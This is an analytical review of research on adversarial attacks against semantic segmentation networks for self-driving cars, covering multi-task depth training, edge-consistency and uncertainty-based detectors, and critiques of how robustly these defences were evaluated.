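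The depth task needs no labels because it uses the motion in ordinary video. When a camera moves, nearby objects shift further across the image than distant ones. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a sideways movement of half a metre, a car at 10 metres shifts by 35 pixels and a building at 50 metres by 7. During training, the network predicts the depth of every pixel in a frame, and a helper network predicts how the camera moved. From these two predictions, the training program redraws the previous and next frames as they would look from the current viewpoint, and compares them with the current frame:

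$$J^{\mathrm{ph}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \min_{t'} \Big( \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}_i\big) + (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{C}\lVert x_{t,i} - x_{t'\to t,i}\rVert_1 \Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current frame and $x_{t'\to t}$ is the redrawn neighbour. SSIM measures how similar two small patches look, and the last term is the difference in colour. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.85, so patch similarity counts most. The minimum uses whichever neighbour fits better at each pixel, because an object hidden in one is often visible in the other. A small extra term keeps the depth map smooth where the image has no edges. If the predicted depth is wrong, the redrawn frame doesn't match the current one, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error.

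Both tasks send gradients back into the shared encoder, where the team mixed them with a weight $\lambda$:

$$g^{\mathrm{total}} = (1-\lambda)\, g^{\mathrm{depth}} + \lambda\, g^{\mathrm{seg}}$$

Each decoder receives only its own gradient, at full strength. In the encoder, depth has nine times the weight of segmentation at $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting for the main robustness tests. The labelled data were the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, and the video data were 28,937 frames from KITTI.

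The second task improved the network even without an attack. On clean Cityscapes images, the mIoU was 63.5% with segmentation alone and 67.4% with depth at $\lambda = 0.1$. On KITTI, for which the network had no segmentation labels, the mIoU rose from 43.0% to 49.6%. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered much more on KITTI. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the KITTI score was only 29.8%, well below the single-task network's 43.0%, while the Cityscapes score was 67.7%.

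Klingner and colleagues then attacked both networks with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. The table gives their $Q$ values on Cityscapes and, in brackets, the absolute mIoU, which is $Q$ times the clean score:

| $\epsilon$ | Segmentation only | With depth training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.8% (40.5%) | 73.6% (49.6%) |
| 2 | 43.9% (27.9%) | 59.9% (40.4%) |
| 4 | 29.6% (18.8%) | 52.2% (35.2%) |
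| 8 | 9.6% (6.1%) | 31.9% (21.5%) |
| 16 | 2.4% (1.5%) | 14.5% (9.8%) |

At $\epsilon = 4$, depth training nearly doubles the absolute score, from about 19% to about 35%, which is an impressive gain for a method that adds no computation at run time. But 35% is still only about half the same network's score on clean images, and at $\epsilon = 16$ both networks are practically useless. Random noise does far less harm. The multi-task network kept 87.5% of its clean score under Gaussian noise of strength 4, compared with 52.2% under FGSM.

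In the top row, a change of a quarter of one brightness level lowers the single-task network's score by more than a third. An ordinary camera image stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding would erase this perturbation. The result therefore applies only to an attacker who can write to the network's input after rounding.

The multi-task network also did better under PGD, the many-step attack, and on the KITTI dataset.

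### Why the second task helps

In one of the team's experiments, the depth gradient had a weight of zero ($\lambda = 1$), so the encoder learned nothing from the depth task. This network still did better on clean Cityscapes images than the one trained on segmentation alone. The result suggests that networks trained with a depth task are harder to mislead for a simpler reason than a better understanding of the scene from learning about distance.

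Klingner and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread over the current batch of images. The KITTI frames passed through the encoder during training and affected these statistics, even though they contributed no gradient. The team concludes that the benefit comes at least partly from the variety of images the depth task provides. Both networks received 12 images per training step, all from Cityscapes for the single-task network and six from each dataset for the multi-task network, so the number of images can't explain the benefit.

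This experiment measured clean accuracy, and robustness could have a different cause. But the attack results also give some evidence that learning depth isn't the cause. When the team repeated the FGSM test with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $0.6$, the gain on Cityscapes hardly depended on the setting. If learning depth protected the network, giving it more weight in training should help more. Attacking the $\lambda = 1$ network would be a better test. If it resisted FGSM as well as the others, carmakers could get the same benefit by mixing in unlabelled images, without training on depth.

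Other researchers disagree about the general claim. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued from theory and experiments on two datasets that attacks become harder as they target more tasks at once. They also found that training on several tasks made networks more robust to attacks on a single one. Only the second finding is relevant to the Braunschweig network, because once the depth decoder is removed, an attacker has only one output to change.

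In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) set out to tone down such claims. They found that blindly adding tasks, or adjusting the weights between them, gives "a false sense of robustness", and that the choice of task matters. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that the more layers tasks share, the more easily an attack on one carries over to another.

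This is consistent with the Braunschweig results, since depth may be one of the tasks that help. But it counts against the broader advice at the end of the paper by Klingner and colleagues, who tested one additional task on one small network and recommended training on several tasks to make models more robust.

### Stronger attacks

A more serious doubt concerns the attacks. FGSM and PGD, as Klingner and colleagues used them, try to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, show why this works badly on segmentation. If the network gives a pixel's correct class the probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that class's score is $p - 1$. A correctly classified pixel with $p = 0.9$ contributes $-0.1$, while a misclassified pixel with $p = 0.01$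 contributes $-0.99$, almost ten times as much. Misclassified pixels therefore dominate the gradient, even though the attack gains nothing by changing them further.

Croce and colleagues designed three attacks that avoid this. One ignores pixels that are already misclassified. Another uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence as its error measure, whose gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ does. The third gives pixels of rare classes more weight, to lower the mIoU and not just pixel accuracy. They run all three on each image and keep the worst result.

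They tried this on DDC-AT, a network that Xu and colleagues had made apparently robust through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. On the photographs of Pascal VOC, with a cap of 8, its pixel accuracy fell from 92.8% to 0.0%. In Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, the same method fails on Cityscapes, and the steps of the failure are instructive:

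| Attack on DDC-AT, cap of about 8 | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| PGD, 6 steps | 28.7% |
| PGD, 120 steps | 14.3% |
| Attack on output and internal features, 120 steps | 0.5% |

After six steps of PGD, DDC-AT had a $Q$ of 0.40, and a reader could reasonably have called it fairly robust. The multi-task network from Braunschweig had a $Q$ of 0.32 at $\epsilon = 8$ after a single step. A single step is a weak attack, so this score can't rule out that the multi-task network would also fall to zero under a stronger one. The comparison doesn't prove that it would, because the two networks and their training are different.

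Neither Croce and colleagues nor Halmosi and colleagues tested the Braunschweig models, though they discuss some of the defences in passing. Halmosi and colleagues call multi-task training "a very promising direction" but doubt how well it carries over to other tasks and datasets. In an earlier version of their paper, Croce and colleagues list the Wiener filter among defences whose designers had tested them only with limited attacks.

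Some networks partly survive the stronger tests. Croce and colleagues started adversarial training from a classifier that was already robust, and their network kept an mIoU of 34.6% on Pascal VOC at a cap of 8, compared with 75.9% on clean images. In their 2021 overview, Bär and colleagues called the effect of adversarial training marginal and said it was unclear how many attacked images it needs. Halmosi and colleagues have since partly answered that question by running ten attacks on each image. They found that networks trained on half clean and half attacked images had no robustness left. Training only on attacked images helped, but it made networks much less accurate on clean images. On Cityscapes, one network's clean mIoU fell from 66% to 31%, and the attacks reduced it further to 20%.

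They also found that the usual mIoU can hide the loss of small objects. When they calculated the score for each image and then averaged the results, one of the robust networks from Croce and colleagues scored 13% under attack on Pascal VOC, compared with 33% by the usual method. The attacks had deleted small objects and left large ones mostly intact. The Cityscapes networks trained only on attacked images did not show this gap. The gap is still worth checking for in any defence meant for traffic, since a pedestrian at braking distance takes up few pixels.

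## Detecting an attack by comparing edges

A network that fails under a strong attack is less dangerous if the car can detect the failure. Klingner and colleagues' 2022 paper on detection starts from the multi-task design described above but keeps the depth decoder after training. The car then has both a segmentation mask and a depth map of each scene, which should agree on where objects begin and end. A van in front of a building has an outline in the camera image, a boundary between labels in the mask and a jump in distance in the depth map. An attack that scrambles the labels usually breaks or moves some of these edges.

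### From three sets of edges to an alarm

The detector first extracts edges from the photograph, the mask and the depth map. In the photograph, the strength of an edge is the difference between neighbouring pixels, averaged over the three colours. In the mask, the edge value is 1 where neighbouring pixels have different classes and 0 elsewhere. For the depth map, the detector uses differences in inverse depth, $1/d$, scaled to an average of 1 over the image. Using inverse depth gives nearby objects more weight. Before scaling, a jump from 5 to 10 metres changes $1/d$ by 0.1, while a jump from 50 to 55 metres changes it by 0.002.

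The detector then compares the three edge maps in pairs, using SSIM, the measure of patch similarity that also appears in the depth training. Each pair has its own threshold $\theta$:

$$z^{(k,\kappa)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{SSIM}\big(e^{(k)}, e^{(\kappa)}\big) < \theta^{(k,\kappa)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $e^{(k)}$ and $e^{(\kappa)}$ are the two edge maps. The detector raises an alarm if at least two of the three results are 1. The team set the thresholds on clean images so that 5% of these images cause a false alarm.

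The vote allows higher individual thresholds, which catch more attacks. If the three comparisons erred independently, each could wrongly flag 13.5% of clean images and the vote would still wrongly flag only 5%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because any two comparisons share an edge map.

Even on clean images, the edges match only loosely. On KITTI, the average similarity is 0.21 between photograph and mask, 0.36 between photograph and depth, and 0.44 between mask and depth, where 1 is a perfect match. Shadows, road markings and windows create many edges in the photograph that have no counterpart in the other two. The detector therefore checks whether the similarity falls below its usual level.

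### Training the edges to agree

To make such a drop easier to see, Klingner and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement on clean images:

$$J^{\mathrm{con}} = 1 - \frac{1}{6HW} \sum_{i} \sum_{(k,\kappa)} \sum_{n} \mathrm{SSIM}_i\big(e_n^{(k)}, e_n^{(\kappa)}\big)$$

The sums run over all pixels $i$, the three pairs and the two directions $n$ (vertical and horizontal). The 6 is the number of pairs times the number of directions. During training, the mask's edges come from the class probabilities, because the final labels jump from one class to another and have no useful gradient. The team added this term to the segmentation and depth losses with a weight of 0.003.

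The loss has to include all three pairs. When the team trained only the photograph and depth edges to agree, their similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.52, but the similarity between mask and depth fell from 0.41 to 0.24. With all three pairs, each similarity rose by only 0.01 to 0.03, but detection improved much more, with the rate for FGSM at $\epsilon = 8$ on KITTI rising from 70% to 97%. Detection depends on how far the clean and attacked images overlap, so a slightly narrower spread among clean images, which averages don't show, may explain the improvement. The extra term didn't harm segmentation. The mIoU on KITTI was 51.6% with it and 50.1% without.

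### How many attacks it catches

The table gives the share of perturbed images that the detector flags, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. FGSM and PGD attack only the segmentation here.

| Perturbation | KITTI, $\epsilon$ = 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Cityscapes, $\epsilon$ = 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
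| PGD | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6% | 6% | 12% | 99% | 4% | 11% | 65% | 100% |

A detection rate of 5% is no better than chance, because clean images trigger the alarm just as often. The detector therefore cannot distinguish PGD-perturbed images at $\epsilon = 2$ from clean ones on KITTI. Klingner and colleagues write that their method reliably detects all perturbations from $\epsilon = 8$ upwards. This is true for gradient attacks on Cityscapes, but on KITTI the detector misses between a quarter and two fifths of the images perturbed by many-step attacks at $\epsilon = 8$.

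For comparison, the team adapted a method by Hendrycks and Gimpel that flags an image when the network's confidence is unusually low. Across six strengths of FGSM on Cityscapes, from $\epsilon = 1$ to $\epsilon = 32$, the edge detector caught an average of 75% of attacks and the confidence method 62%. The size of this lead depends on which strengths are averaged, because nearly all of it comes from $\epsilon = 2$, where the rates were 43% and 22%, and $\epsilon = 4$, where they were 100% and 50%. Both methods were close to useless at $\epsilon = 1$ and close to perfect at $\epsilon = 16$ and above.

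The second task contributes less than expected. A version that compared only the photograph's edges with those of the depth map averaged 73%, two points below the full vote, even though the attack targeted the segmentation. Either the attack also disturbs the depth map through the shared encoder, or the perturbation adds edges to the photograph. The results for noise suggest that these added edges matter a good deal.

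### What an alarm means

Gaussian noise triggers the detector about as often as FGSM does, so a detection is no evidence that anyone is attacking the car. This matters because noise did far less harm than FGSM in the team's 2020 experiments. On Cityscapes at $\epsilon = 4$, the detector flags nearly every image of either kind, so it hardly distinguishes a minor disturbance from a serious failure.

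Noise spread over the whole photograph creates fine edges everywhere in it. This lowers two of the three similarities, which is enough to trigger an alarm even if the mask and the depth map are still good. The results for salt-and-pepper noise fit this explanation. On a mid-grey image, this noise reaches an average strength of 8 by changing only about one value in 250. Most small patches are therefore untouched, and the detector catches only 12% of these images on KITTI.

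False alarms are a problem even with a perfect camera. The network and detector together process 20 frames per second on the team's graphics card, so a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm per second on average. A car whose planner braked at every alarm would be undriveable. If an hour's drive includes a ten-second attack and the detector catches all 200 attacked frames, the other 71,800 frames still produce about 3,590 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 is real.

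A stricter threshold helps against strong attacks. For FGSM at $\epsilon = 16$ on KITTI, one setting caught every attacked image with no false alarms. But the test had only 200 clean images, and zero errors in 200 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, or about one false alarm every three seconds. For FGSM at $\epsilon = 4$, catching about 90% of attacks causes false alarms on 20% of clean images, or four per second.

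The car could also wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. Five consecutive false alarms would be extremely rare if frames were independent, but neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so a scene that confuses the detector once will probably do so many times. Attackers could also avoid setting off consecutive alarms by perturbing only some frames. *AD²* (2026), a study of driving systems in the CARLA simulator, found that perturbing intermittent frames was enough to degrade driving significantly.

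Newer detectors still have this problem. Qaseem, Kamal and Aman (2026) built a detector into *EGRNet*, a small Cityscapes segmentation network. The detector flags an image if the overall strength of one layer's activations is more than two standard deviations from the average for clean images. If these values follow a bell curve, about 4.6% of clean images will be flagged, which is again nearly one false alarm per second at 20 frames per second. The team suggests better thresholds to reduce false alarms.

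An estimate of how bad the mask is would be more useful to a planner. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), published a year earlier by Klingner, Bär and colleagues in the Braunschweig group, compares the network's estimated depth with lidar measurements. A simple curve, fitted beforehand on noisy and attacked images, then converts the depth accuracy into a predicted mIoU. On KITTI, for a network with a clean mIoU of 39.43%, the prediction was off by 5.33 percentage points on average, down from 6.01 with the group's earlier training method. Averaging over 11 frames reduced the error to 3.02 points but delayed the result by 50 seconds, which is acceptable for detecting the effects of nightfall but too slow to help against an attack.

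This check has an advantage over edge comparison because changing the camera image doesn't change the lidar's measurements. However, it assumes that depth and segmentation get worse together, so if an attack relabels a pedestrian as road and leaves the depth map intact, the predicted mIoU will stay high.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

All the detection rates so far come from attacks designed without regard to the detector. Klingner and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of it. They attacked the depth task, then both tasks together, and finally both tasks with an added reward for keeping the edges consistent. The reward made almost no difference. At $\epsilon = 4$, the detector caught 26% of the PGD images on KITTI without the reward and 28% with it, and on Cityscapes the rate stayed between 83% and 85%.

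The team attributes the attack's failure to a conflict between its two goals, since wrecking the outputs destroys the edges that the attacker wants to preserve. That is plausible, but the attack may also have failed for technical reasons. The real detector works with final labels, which give the attacker no gradient to follow, so the attack used the smoother training loss instead. If the reward was also small compared with the other terms, it would barely have influenced the perturbation. The paper gives detection rates for these attacks but not the edge similarities they achieved, which would show whether the reward had any effect. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) warn that, in general, a defence can look stronger than it is when an attack can't optimise through it.

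The team also ran O-PGD, a variant of PGD that Bryniarski and colleagues designed to evade detectors. It had beaten several good detectors in image classification. On Cityscapes it evaded detection no better than ordinary PGD, but on KITTI at $\epsilon = 8$ the detector missed 38% of the images, more than for any other gradient attack in the comparison.

The team nevertheless writes in the results section that the method "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". In the conclusion, they write only that such an attacker "cannot easily fool" it. The second wording is closer to the evidence, which shows that a few informed attacks with standard settings did not do much better than uninformed ones.

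All of these attacks try to cause as much error as possible, which makes them the easiest to detect. The 2022 tests don't include smaller attacks, such as removing one pedestrian from the mask. In an image of 192 × 640 pixels, the resolution the network was trained on, a pedestrian of 20 × 60 pixels covers about 1% of the area. Deleting that pedestrian hardly changes a similarity averaged over the whole image, so the detector could only catch the attack through the noise that the perturbation adds to the photograph.

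A later detector gives some idea of what informed attackers can achieve. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, compare the outputs of two networks. One draws boxes around objects and the other outlines each object with a mask. The consistency score is based on the share of objects that both networks label the same way at roughly the same place. It averaged 0.91 on clean images and fell to 0.34 when both networks were attacked at once. When the attack also aimed for consistent outputs, the score was 0.52, and both networks still missed or misjudged nearly everything. So fooling the networks conflicts only partly with keeping their outputs consistent, at least for these networks.

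The detector still worked against the informed attack. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95, which means that a random attacked image had a lower consistency score than a random clean one 95% of the time. Against attacks on a single network, the best pairs of networks reached 99.9%. But the informed attack, too, did far more damage than an attacker would need to hide one person.

Detection rates are much lower in image classification, where researchers have tested detectors against informed attackers for longer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network to recognise attacks aimed at it. With about 5% false alarms and a cap of 8 per pixel, it caught 39% to 47% of successful attacks on three datasets of small photographs. When they limited the perturbation's overall size instead, the rate fell below 3% on two of the datasets. A segmentation detector might do better, because street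 scenes contain more structure to check than a photograph with a single label. Still, a rate near 100% against a capable informed attacker would be exceptional, so it deserves more testing than two weights and one specialised attack.

### Faint and local changes

Klingner and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. PGD at $\epsilon = 4$ or below can cause serious segmentation errors that the detector misses. The detector may also miss changes confined to part of the image, such as a printed patch, because it averages similarity over the whole image.

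They suggest running the detector separately on parts of the image to catch local changes. This should work better against patches but makes false alarms harder to control. If 20 regions each had a 5% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, 64% of clean frames would contain at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per region, and a threshold that strict would miss more attacks.

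Chen and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to compare objects instead. To test their detector, they had a car with a front camera approach a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern, starting 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the box-drawing network missed the sign but the other network still found it, and the detector logged the mismatch. The result is encouraging, but the pattern was computed against only one of the two networks.

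The Braunschweig team proposes using the detector against strong attacks and robust training to make the network withstand weak ones. They put the boundary between strong and weak attacks at an $\epsilon$ between 4 and 8. Their KITTI results suggest a higher boundary, because the detector catches only 62% to 74% of many-step attacks at $\epsilon = 8$ and does not exceed 95% until $\epsilon = 16$. The network would then have to withstand all attacks below 16, and the multi-task network from 2020 fell far short of that.

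There is also a theoretical reason to expect detection to be hard. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers a classifier with an alarm that, for every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or raises the alarm. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that needs no alarm and is right for every perturbation up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an attacked image, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that doesn't set off the alarm. The clean original is one such image, so the search always succeeds. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ away from the original, so its label must be right.

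The search would take far too long to be practical, but the existence of such a classifier helps to check claims about detectors. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests completely broke many of those detectors.

The proof is about classification, but the same steps work for segmentation if "an acceptable mask" replaces "the right label". If robust training handled every attack below $\epsilon = 8$ and detection caught every attack from 8 to 32, one could build a network that gives acceptable masks up to 16 with no alarm. Even the adversarially trained network of Croce and colleagues, one of the better ones, lost more than half of its mIoU at $\epsilon = 8$. The proposal is a sensible way to make attacks harder, but a complete defence built this way would be a major breakthrough, and the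 2022 results give no evidence of one.

### Detectors based on uncertainty

Other researchers look for signs of an attack in the network's own probabilities. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, use the entropy of each pixel's probabilities, which measures how undecided the network is. In the scaled form of their later work, it is

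$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{s} P(s \mid i, x) \log P(s \mid i, x)$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. The value is 0 if the network is certain and 1 if it considers all classes equally likely. With 19 classes, a pixel at 51% pedestrian and 49% road has an entropy of 0.24, and one at 99% and 1% has 0.02. The simplest detector averages this over the image and applies a threshold. A better one combines several such averages in a small statistical model, trained on clean images and one weak attack and then tested on other attacks. Neither requires a depth map or any change to the segmentation network.

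This approach did well on the kind of attack missing from the edge detector's tests. When the attack deleted all pedestrians from Cityscapes masks, the best detector classified up to 96.89% of images correctly as clean or attacked. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) tested five networks in a larger study, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, and report an average accuracy of 89.36%. They chose the best threshold for each case after the fact, so this figure is somewhat optimistic and can't be compared with a detection rate at 5% false alarms. If the errors were split evenly between clean and attacked images, more than 10% of clean frames would cause an alarm, or about two false alarms per second at 20 frames per second.

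The method is weakest against iterative FGSM without a specific target. This attack often produces masks with a few large regions that the network labels confidently but wrongly, so entropy is of little use for detecting it. Edge comparison should do well here, because such a mask lacks most of the boundaries visible in the photograph. On Cityscapes, Klingner and colleagues detected 86% of images attacked this way at $\epsilon = 4$ and 99% at $\epsilon = 8$. The two kinds of detector could therefore complement each other, but Maag and colleagues did not compare them. In their papers, they name only a 2018 method by Xiao and colleagues as an earlier detector for segmentation, and not the one from Braunschweig.

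Maag's group also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the detector, even if they know everything about the segmentation network. *AD²* makes the same assumption, arguing that an attack that accounts for the detector would need sound or electromagnetic patterns too precise to produce in practice. An attacker who can write to the image data directly doesn't face that obstacle. The detector is also hard to keep secret once it is installed in thousands of cars, since anyone who buys one can take it apart.
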